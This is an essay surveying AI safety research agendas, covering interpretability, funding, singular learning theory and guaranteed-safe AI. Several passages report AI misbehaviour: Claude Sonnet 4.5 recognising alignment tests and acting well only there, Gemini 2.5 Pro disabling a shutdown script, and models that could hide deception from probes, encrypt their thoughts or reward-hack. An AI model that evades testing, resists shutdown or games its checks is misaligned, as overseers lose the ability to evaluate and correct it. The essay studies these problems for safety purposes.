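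Drori's other main test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can predict the pronoun correctly by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work when the two people are of opposite genders, as they were in every sentence Drori gave the algorithm. The full model was also right 81 per cent of the time when the genders were the same, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and failed almost every time on same-gender sentences, so reading them would give a clear but wrong account of the model.

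Drori disabled parts of the model by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they gave circuits of around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He blames the search algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. He also warns against optimising only for small circuits with low loss, which the 2025 paper used as its main measure of interpretability.

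One commenter who had seen similar problems in related work suggested a tougher test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the other nodes to disable. A circuit that works only because the disabled parts happen to cancel each other out would fail this test.

Gao also counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious, though he says it gives up some rigour to handle leading models. The method relies on auxiliary networks called cross-layer transcoders. Drori expected its explanations to be more faithful than his circuits but thought somebody should check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented in 2026, describes one way the transcoders can go wrong. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew in advance, a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of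 single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses the problem that a weight may do one job in the circuit under study and another elsewhere. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. In October, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extended the approach from code to simple English stories. Of 15 further circuits, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.95, where 1 means that the circuit alone fully reproduces the model's behaviour. The median circuit needed 12. But these scores also come from disabling parts of the network, so Drori's question about what a good score proves applies to them too.

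### DeepMind's change of direction

When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete understanding, it also announced a new way of working. The team now starts with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safe arrival of highly capable AI, and looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would indicate progress towards that goal. A good proxy task is one where success would persuade the researchers that they had got closer to the goal. They may explore freely for a while, ideally about two weeks, but must then show that their findings help with a proxy task. The task can be simply to predict what a model will do, provided the prediction could turn out false.

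The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. In the first half of 2024, the team measured its progress largely by the autoencoders' reconstruction error. The error fell, but nobody knew how much was acceptable or what a slight reduction would let anyone do. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but wasn't realistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave as the announcement came out, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in those six months.

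The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder would work better on unfamiliar data because people could understand its parts. This was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity. But sparse autoencoders were good for finding explanations that nobody had thought of. The team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them.

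Its favourite example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal activity on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real conversation, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had not helped at all here.

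The example shows that a crude method can rescue a safety test, which is very useful to a company about to release a model. The 8 per cent figure is harder to interpret. The suppression was only partial, so the true rate could be higher. DeepMind also mentions that the subtracted signal might have been related to misalignment itself, so removing it might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the team doesn't believe this happened. Someone who fully understood the model could settle both questions. The method worked partly because the researchers had a good idea of what to look for, since people had been predicting for years that models would learn to spot tests.

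The argument over methods reflects a disagreement about the future. DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will look broadly like today's models, and that the best preparation is to study the most advanced models available. It is wary of toy models and tiny language models because their quirks may not occur in other models. Gao's programme depends on small models, and he expects later systems to be very different from today's. If the first dangerous systems resemble current ones and are only a few years away, an interpretable GPT-1 will probably come too late to matter. If they are further away or the technology changes more, DeepMind's methods may not carry over to them.

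Neither side wants the other to stop. DeepMind says it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with enough time, and it wants a larger share of interpretability researchers, but not all of them, to become pragmatic. It has given up on completeness itself partly because it suspects that networks have some clear structure that explains most of what matters, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance and that nobody has made much progress on understanding.

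### The argument from weaker goals

In reply to Gao, a commenter asked what ambitious interpretability means and what it would make possible, and considered three versions of the goal.

Complete understanding, in the strongest sense, means that a person understands an AI system well enough to answer any question about it without handing it to another machine. The commenter considers this unattainable because the world is very detailed, a capable AI takes in much of that detail, and no human mind could hold it all.

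The standard could instead be that the person can answer any particular question, given enough time to look up the relevant details. The commenter thinks this fails for the same reason. Being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure in the network would overturn it, which again means accounting for the whole network. The problem is worst for the questions Olah cared about. For example, a single lie disproves the claim that a model never lies, but proving the claim requires ruling out every part of the network that might produce one.

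The remaining option is to give up certainty and look for good heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but are much more reliable than pragmatic methods. The Alignment Research Center is trying to formalize such arguments mathematically. The commenter was once more hopeful about this approach but now thinks that real networks make it hard in practice. One difficulty is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one, so an important part can look unimportant. Another is negative heads, which are attention heads that make the model's eventual answer less likely, so part of a circuit works against the circuit's own result. The commenter also questions whether such a modest goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

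The first two steps of this argument are convincing. Gao wrote that full understanding might not be possible, and his measures don't require anybody to hold a whole network in their head. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to similar scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. But biologists have been very successful without completely understanding a single animal, so his comparison supports continuing the research more than it supports aiming for complete understanding.

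The last step is weaker, because two projects can both fall short of full understanding and still differ in what their researchers do next. Gao's team would try to explain more of the network, under stricter tests, whether or not the explanation was useful yet. DeepMind's would drop a line of work that helped with no task. The commenter liked most of the ambitious agendas, thought many were more likely to apply to very different future systems, and suspected that the two of them disagreed little about what to do. The commenter objected to making something probably impossible the aim.

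Another commenter defended the ambitious programme by asking how far each approach could eventually go. Many pragmatic safety methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it. A developer might train a probe to detect deception, then adjust the model until the probe no longer detects any. But this rewards the model for hiding its deception from the probe as much as for giving it up. The signal therefore becomes less trustworthy as the developer relies on it more, which limits how useful the method can be.

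The commenter expects that ambitious interpretability could eventually achieve much more. Developers who understand why a model deceives could correct the cause instead of training against the symptom, and deception may also be harder to hide from a full explanation than from a single signal. Another reply suggested that the danger was even greater, since in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late.

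Nobody has yet shown that ambitious methods have this advantage. Drori's circuits gave false explanations because an algorithm had optimised for small size and low loss, even though no deception was involved. A model under pressure to look harmless might exploit the same weakness. Presumably only explanations that pass the strict tests have the higher ceiling, and so far none do. The commenter argues for carrying on because a direction should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now.

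### Did ambition make the research worse?

Shlegeris objected to mechanistic interpretability mainly because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. Nanda and his team, who work in the field, make the related criticism that the hope of complete understanding led people to choose worse projects.

Nanda thinks the hope of complete understanding tied interpretability to a narrow idea of how it could help, in which researchers would reverse-engineer a whole model and then declare with certainty that it contained no deception. He thinks this drew attention away from easier questions that are still valuable. For example, if a model introduces a security hole into important code, finding out whether it was malicious or merely confused requires a careful account of that one incident.

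His team also noticed that they and others strongly preferred exciting, intellectually satisfying techniques. They contrast this with their own investigation into why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they never needed to look inside the network. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a big convert to probes, which he called really boring but effective.

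A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, put more of the blame on the community. He thought the approach had dominated for so long partly because of the community's culture of "genius worship", and that its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

A 2026 result gives some support to the complaint about complicated tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Autoencoders had appealed to researchers largely because they believed ordinary neurons were too tangled to use. But the result came from researchers trying to trace circuits, and such work might well have produced it sooner if more people had compared the new tools with plain neurons.

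*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, makes the opposite accusation, that practical tasks crowd out understanding. Researchers who study a network's internals have to do that extra work and still compete with methods that ignore the internals. The work that survives is whatever did well on the task, and it may not have taught anyone how the model works. DeepMind's shutdown case fits both accusations, because the team got its answer quickly and with little effort but learned very little about what goes on inside Gemini.

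What happened in 2024 doesn't clearly count against ambition itself. The team aimed for complete understanding but measured its progress by a number it couldn't interpret. Gao would presumably say the team needed stricter tests of whether its explanations were true, and Nanda says it needed tests of whether they were useful. But the ambitious goal made the mistake easier, because any improvement in the number could pass for a step towards complete understanding.

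### Who has to understand?

The dispute suggests a workable rule. An interpretability project is ambitious if its researchers judge it by how much of a network they can correctly explain, and pragmatic if they judge it by how well it does on a safety task. Two readers of a paper could usually agree on which measure it used, so the rule should be fairly reliable. It also fits how Gao and DeepMind describe their own work.

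The rule fits Braun's usage less well, since it would count even a slightly better sparse autoencoder as ambitious. It can sort programmes, but it is little help in judging how ambitious any one project within them is.

The goal of complete understanding also leaves open who should have that understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, proposes training specialised AI assistants to interpret other models. It keeps the goal of complete understanding but gives up on any person ever having it. Instead, the assistant would have it, and people would ask the assistant questions. This avoids the objection that no human mind could hold all the detail, and the proposal includes practical measures of progress that DeepMind might approve of.

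In 2023, Olah considered handing the analysis to AI and was prepared to accept this if nothing else could keep up, but he still hoped that people could do it themselves. His reluctance was partly aesthetic, and he compared it to many people's dislike of the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. He worried more that people who use one AI to check whether another is safe first need a reason to trust the one doing the checking.

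## Ambition as mathematical work: one funder's test and the money it counts

In reply to Braun's post of May 2026, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said he could quickly think of around $40 million in grants from the past year that met three conditions. The grants paid for technical research, the researchers were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature very well, and they were using mathematical methods "to strive for higher-assurance safety". Higher assurance here means having stronger grounds to believe a system is safe than passing tests can give.

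He did not think $40 million was enough, and wrote that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on ambitious work. But the sum was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, spends in a year, and more than Coefficient Giving had spent on its two flagship calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. Many of the grants were only a few months old, so Coefficient Giving had not yet published or paid all of them.

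The grantmaker thought the figure gave a kind of upper bound on how strongly funders could be discouraging ambition. It does rule out the extreme case, in which mathematical proposals get nothing, but it is otherwise a weak bound because a total leaves out the proposals that failed. Suppose a funder receives 50 good mathematical proposals and 100 good incremental ones, each for $2 million, and accepts 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. Mathematics gets $40 million, but a mathematical proposal has a 40 per cent chance of being funded and an incremental one has an 80 per cent chance. If only 25 mathematical proposals had arrived, the same $40 million would mean an 80 per cent chance for both kinds, and so no bias. Braun had never claimed that ambitious work goes unfunded. He wrote that all the directions he named had some funding, but he worried that proposals without good short-term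 milestones are very hard to evaluate.

### A condition about people

The grantmaker had practical reasons to define a kind of research by what the researcher has read, odd as that is. Mathematicians can prove many theorems about neural networks that have no bearing on whether a network will turn against its users. Someone who knows the arguments about how a system could behave well in training and badly afterwards is more likely to pick a theorem that matters, and a grantmaker who knows the applicants can judge in minutes whether they know those arguments. The condition also suits the question in the thread. Braun was worried about the incentives on AI safety researchers, so it made sense to count the money available to them.

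As part of a definition, this condition gives strange results. Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who created singular learning theory, was working on a problem in statistics long before anybody used the theory for alignment. Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply it to alignment, easily meets the condition. If Murfet and a statistician who had never heard of LessWrong proved the same theorem, only Murfet's proof would count. Outsiders would also find the condition hard to apply, since a published list of grants doesn't show what each researcher has read.

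Coefficient Giving itself now pays to bring in people who would fail this condition. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the mathematicians Tsimerman hopes to attract presumably don't know the LessWrong literature yet, so the best of them could do ambitious research for some time before it counted as ambitious under this condition.

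The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone further in looking outside the community. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* introduces the first grants from its Alignment Project, which cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One grant goes to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. They plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what changes when designers can choose what the system remembers and forgets. This is technical and mathematical work on controlling advanced AI, but whether it passes the grantmaker's test depends on what the economists read.

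One could replace the condition by asking whether the proposal describes a way for AI to become misaligned and explains how the research would help. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did something like this in early 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the listed topics, but warned them that they might have to connect their proposals to the dangers it described. Two readers of the same proposal could check whether it made that connection.

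### Brains, timetables and proofs

Byrnes, one of Braun's clear examples, works on one of the most fundamental questions in alignment, but his work fails the mathematical condition because he argues mostly in prose. Gao's sparse circuits probably fail too, because they rest on experiments. Counting anything that uses equations as mathematical would admit them, but it would also admit all of machine learning. Of the four directions Braun listed, deep learning theory and the more formal part of agent foundations clearly meet the condition.

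It also includes much work that Braun was not talking about, above all formal verification. In formal verification, an engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. The engineer then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible lists. Verification therefore gives higher assurance than testing, and engineers have relied on it for decades where mistakes are expensive, such as in the design of computer chips.

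Nobody knows how to write "does what its users intend" as a specification that a computer could check. So for now, the proofs cover the software around an AI system or narrow properties of the system, but not its aims.

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is a mixed portfolio. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder of high-risk research, and it is backing 15 small projects with up to £500,000 each. They include Murfet's work on singular learning theory and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Others are a benchmark for verifying ordinary software and a project on verifying constraint programming, a technique for solving problems such as timetabling. Verified timetabling software would be useful, but it is hard to see how it would bring the step change in controlling AI that Braun had in mind.

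ARIA's better-known programme in this area has also moved towards ordinary software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency redirected the programme in response to rapid advances in AI. It now wants an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products very quickly, and it plans to demonstrate the toolkit's value in cybersecurity.

Verification of this sort may still help with misalignment. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), the grantmaker Jake Mendel says he is reasonably excited about it, partly because it could reduce reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without achieving the task's purpose. A coding agent that has to supply a machine-checked proof can't succeed with an incorrect program that passes the tests, though it could still exploit a careless specification.

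Mendel says that a researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later founded Theorem, a formal software verification company. Mendel calls the venture ambitious, and it was ambitious in scale, since the plan was a hundred times larger than the original request. But a large plan doesn't necessarily address a deep problem, and a project can be mathematical without being large or deep.

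### Singular learning theory

Murfet's agenda is a good example of what the mathematical condition is presumably for. A great many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, but some of them would behave differently in situations the data didn't cover. Murfet uses singular learning theory to study which settings the data will favour, and how that changes as the amount of data grows.

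A solution can be treated as a region of similar settings. In Bayesian statistics, a setting with average loss *L* on *n* training examples gets a probability proportional to e^(−nL), so settings that predict the data better are more probable. A region's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its settings. A region can therefore have a high probability because its best setting has a very low loss, or because it contains many settings that are nearly as good as its best one.

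The theory measures this second advantage with a number, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of the set of settings whose loss is within ε of the region's best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For example, if a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and the loss is a² + b², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight does nothing and the loss is just a², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. The strip shrinks more slowly because only one weight has to be near its best value, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

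In classical statistical models, λ is always half the number of weights. Many of a neural network's weights are redundant or can make up for one another, and mathematicians call such models singular. Their λ can be far smaller than half the number of weights, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a solution's complexity.

With *n* examples, only settings within about 1/n of the best loss keep much probability. Their volume is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), which makes the region's probability proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a sum that physicists would recognise as a free energy:

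F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest *F* is the most probable. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, so with enough data a complicated solution can become the most probable even if it is only slightly more accurate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.099 and a λ of 200. Their free energies, with natural logarithms, are:

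| Training examples | Simple solution | Complicated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,691 | 101,763 |
| 2.19 million | 219,730 | 219,730 |
| 4 million | 400,760 | 399,040 |

The simple solution is more probable until *n* reaches about 2.2 million, where 0.001 × *n* equals 150 × log *n*. The change is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. At the crossing point the two solutions are equally probable, and another 10,000 examples, less than half a per cent more data, make the complicated solution more than 10,000 times as probable as the simple one.

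The loss falls by only 0.001 in the process, so a developer who watches the loss might miss the change. Safety researchers would like to predict such a change if the two solutions also behave differently outside training, for example because one follows a rule everywhere and the other has learned exceptions to it. They could use estimates of λ to decide when to look for it.

The formula favours accurate and simple solutions, whether or not they are safe. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who also have a grant from the Alignment Project, raise the possibility that a misaligned solution could be simpler than a safe one. They want to find out whether developers could steer training from simple, misaligned solutions towards complex, aligned ones.

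One weakness in the argument is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Developers train real networks by making many small adjustments, and a network may get stuck in one region long after the formula gives another a higher probability. Silverstein and Ganguli are also working on a training method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, theorems about probabilities would apply more directly to the networks people build.

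Even then, the theory would answer only part of the question. Murfet has since helped to start an organisation called Resolution, whose founders write in their launch announcement that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but that somebody would still have to decide what behaviour to aim for and be able to recognise it. For that they hope to use scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

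### How much money is it now?

The grantmaker's total soon went out of date. In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit originally called Sequent, announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the group where Murfet directed research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution has since merged with Timaeus and is approaching 30 staff.

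The $40 million can't include this grant, whose base alone is 2.7 times as large. It may include earlier grants to Timaeus or to others who have joined Resolution, but the grantmaker didn't list what he had counted. Adding this grant to the $40 million gives between $148 million and $200 million, roughly four to five times the original figure.

That sum counts all of Resolution's work as mathematics, but the organisation will also spend heavily on experiments, engineers and computing power, partly so that AI systems can do some of the research. If only half of the base grant pays for mathematical work, the total is $94 million. The grantmaker's rule sorts projects and provides no way to divide the budget of an organisation that combines theory with experiment.

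The grant weakens Braun's claim about incentives, at least for established researchers. Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Six weeks after first talking to Coefficient Giving, it had a confirmed grant that could exceed that amount. It offers much higher pay than non-profits and universities usually do, though it won't match the shares that employees of leading AI companies receive. But few people could have written a more legible proposal. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at AISI and had helped to develop, at OpenAI and DeepMind, the now standard practice of training models on human judgements of their answers. An unknown theorist will find it harder to get funding. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that recruiting potential mentors may leave such researchers with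 fewer opportunities.

The Alignment Project adds a smaller sum from other sources. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, or about $36 million at an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. (Resolution's founders, some of whom ran the project, put the total at £30 million.) UK AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many others as backers. Coefficient Giving is not among them, so the money does not appear to overlap with the $40 million, although some researchers may hold grants from both. AISI reports that 60 of more than 800 applications succeeded, a rate of at most 7.5 per cent. There is no comparable rate for the $40 million, and showing a bias would also require the rate for incremental research.

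Coefficient Giving reports two other sums of about $40 million, which are easy to confuse with the grantmaker's. Its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants of all kinds in 2024. In February 2025, the funder announced that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its call for proposals.

That call shows that mathematics had a small place in the funder's plans at the time. It listed 21 research areas, and only two were in the group closest to the grantmaker's test, "Trust from first principles". In one, researchers would use a network's internal structure to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in random samples. In the other, they would develop theory about why models generalise as they do, which is where singular learning theory fits most naturally. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, including the work on rare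 behaviour. The other seven were mostly experiments on language models, such as attempts to make them misbehave. It warned of a high bar for three areas, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

The call also explained that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. Staffing seems to have mattered a good deal. Before he became a grantmaker, Mendel had spent most of his time on what he calls "wacky theory math ideas". Replying to his post, a colleague wrote that without him the funder would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability, because he found better proposals and could defend them. A critic who had held three calls with the funder also replied. He thought it could support what people with a deep technical picture of alignment would choose, but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked that picture. If either is right,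 the amount that goes to mathematical research depends partly on whether the funder employs somebody who can understand it.

All these sums look different beside the funder's total spending, which has grown very fast:

| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The grantmaker's total | About $40 million | A year of grants to mid-2026 that pass his test |
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | One organisation, for theory and experiments |
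| Alignment Project | £27 million | Research in many fields, paid for by other funders |
| 2025 call for proposals | About $40 million expected | 21 areas of technical safety |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety team | $40 million in 2024, over $140 million expected in 2025 | All its grants |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | All its grants |

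The grantmaker's $40 million is about 11 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed in the last of these categories in 2025. With the whole Resolution grant added, the total is at most 20 per cent of the $1 billion expected for 2026. Both shares are rough because his year straddles two calendar years. Still, the technical team spent $40 million in total in 2024, and by mid-2026 one grantmaker could think of that much for mathematical work alone.

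A different meaning of "ambitious" would give a far larger total. Coefficient Giving writes that it wants its grantees to "raise their ambitions", and its examples are mainly about growth. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Together, these two grants are more than three times the grantmaker's $40 million, and neither organisation is mainly known for mathematics. Someone who takes Coefficient Giving's "ambitions" to mean more theory could be badly wrong about where the money is going.

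### What a theorem tells a funder now

Until recently, a hard new theorem in a proposal was good evidence that its author had rare skill and had thought about the problem for a long time. AI has weakened that evidence. By mid-2026, leading AI models had refuted Paul Erdős's long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The founders of Resolution call this a dramatic example of the mathematical research such models can now do.

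A researcher can now submit a correct and difficult theorem that they could not have proved alone, so a grantmaker who takes the theorem as a sign of depth may misjudge the proposal. The mathematical condition also becomes easier to meet. If ARIA's fleets of AI agents work as planned, formally verified software will be cheap, and much routine engineering will count as mathematical work towards higher assurance.

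But the models that refuted the conjecture had an exact statement to work on, which Erdős posed in 1946. The refutation may well have needed new ideas, but nobody had to decide in 2026 what the problem meant. Alignment researchers usually lack such an exact statement. In singular learning theory, for example, an AI system could prove many theorems about the ideal Bayesian learner without helping anyone decide whether that learner represents a real network well enough.

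Resolution's founders made a similar point in their launch announcement, suggesting that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. They thought AI systems did not yet match the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove, though they expected machines to do so eventually. They also admitted that their own theories and proofs would be toys, so simplified that experiments would still be informative even after a formal proof.

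The founders want mathematics anyway, partly because it makes AI labour easier to supervise. An AI system can produce far more research than people have time to read, and much of it may be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Proofs give supervisors a second filter besides experiments, and the founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is a good reason for a funder to favour mathematical projects, but it concerns how easily people can check and automate the work, an advantage that an unambitious project could also have.

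The change may help most where alignment researchers know precisely what they want to find out. Resolution's founders mention one such area, the study of heuristic arguments, where researchers have been producing conjectures in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. AI may now settle some of these quickly. If it does, much of the ambitious work will have been turning a vague worry about neural networks into a precise conjecture, before work on the proof begins.

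## Ambition as higher assurance

The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving counted mathematical projects as ambitious because he thought mathematics could lead to higher assurance. Another criterion is to call a project ambitious if it seeks more assurance than testing can give, whether or not it uses mathematics. This includes some research that the mathematical criterion excludes, such as Olah's search for a complete list of a network's features.

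### From a test result to a proof

Suppose a company has trained a coding assistant and wants to assure its customers that it won't put security holes into their programs. The company could make five kinds of claim, roughly in order of strength:

| Kind of claim | What the company could say | What could make it wrong or useless |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | It added no security hole in 1,000 test tasks | Nearly any task outside the tests |
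| Statistical bound | On tasks like these, it adds one less than 0.3 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence | Customers' tasks differ from the tests, or the assistant can tell them apart |
| Explanation | It avoids security holes because of this mechanism, which also works on new kinds of task | The explanation is false or leaves something out |
| Asymptotic guarantee | With enough training of this kind, the chance of a security hole becomes tolerably small | Real training breaks the assumptions, or nobody can afford enough of it |
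| Proof relative to a world model | No program that passes our checker contains a security hole, as we define one | The definition is wrong, or real computers don't behave like the model |

Claims lower in the table cover more. A test result covers only the tasks the assistant has already done, and a statistical bound extends this to more tasks of the same kind. An explanation can cover situations nobody tested. An asymptotic guarantee concerns a way of training, so it can apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. A proof covers every case its model of the world allows, including those nobody thought of. The order is rough, since an explanation of one network and a guarantee about a training method are answers to different questions.

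### Where tests run out

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

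Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use a looser rule. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is only probable, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without one.

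One in a million is also a high failure rate for a popular product. At that rate, an assistant that handles a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times daily. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in *N* uses on average, a developer needs 3*N* tests without a failure. Nobody can run enough tests to rule out a catastrophe that must never happen.

The formula also assumes that each trial adds new evidence. Three million prompts made by filling in 3,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials. And it assumes that deployment resembles testing. Suppose an assistant misbehaves only when it has access to real money, which happens in one test in ten million but in one real task in a hundred. It will very likely pass three million tests and then fail on 1 per cent of its real tasks.

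People can also search for the rare failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. ARIA gives the example of Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player who beat programs considered stronger than AlphaGo. He had learned that they fail to detect when a ring of their own stones is about to be captured. This weakness was hard to see from their many wins in ordinary games.

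Running more trials adds little assurance if a system can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, because a system that behaves well only when tested would have the same clean record after three million trials as a safe one. AIcrowd, which runs a contest for better methods, doubts that a sufficiently capable system would be fooled by "honey-pots" (staged opportunities to misbehave).

### Guaranteed safe AI

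Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to start from the bottom of the table. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in that model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

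One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates a molecule's structure to the diseases it could cause, the specification sets a limit on the risk, and the AI system may approve a sequence only if it can verify that the risk is below the limit.

The verifier can check an output instead of the system that produced it, so the AI can stay a black box. People don't have to follow the proof either. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people can read that program. This partly answers Olah's worry about using one AI to check another, because the final check doesn't require trusting an AI.

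However, a proof's reliability depends on the accuracy of its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is only 37 per cent for a proof that covers 10,000 steps. Raising it to 99.9999 per cent would require an ε of about one in ten billion. Establishing that by testing would take some 30 billion correct predictions in a row.

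So the approach moves much of the testing from the AI system to the world model. That is still an improvement, since people can test the parts of a world model separately, and a model of how molecules interact won't change its predictions because somebody is checking them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less certain. They add that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated plan against humanity would also need accurate predictions, so accurate predictions must be possible. They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

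The last reply is the best. The argument from dangerous plans shows only that some machine could have an accurate model, which people might be unable to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the verifier could instead check the specification against a set of things people might do. But for a chatbot, this check could rule out nearly every answer, since somebody could use almost any advice to do harm.

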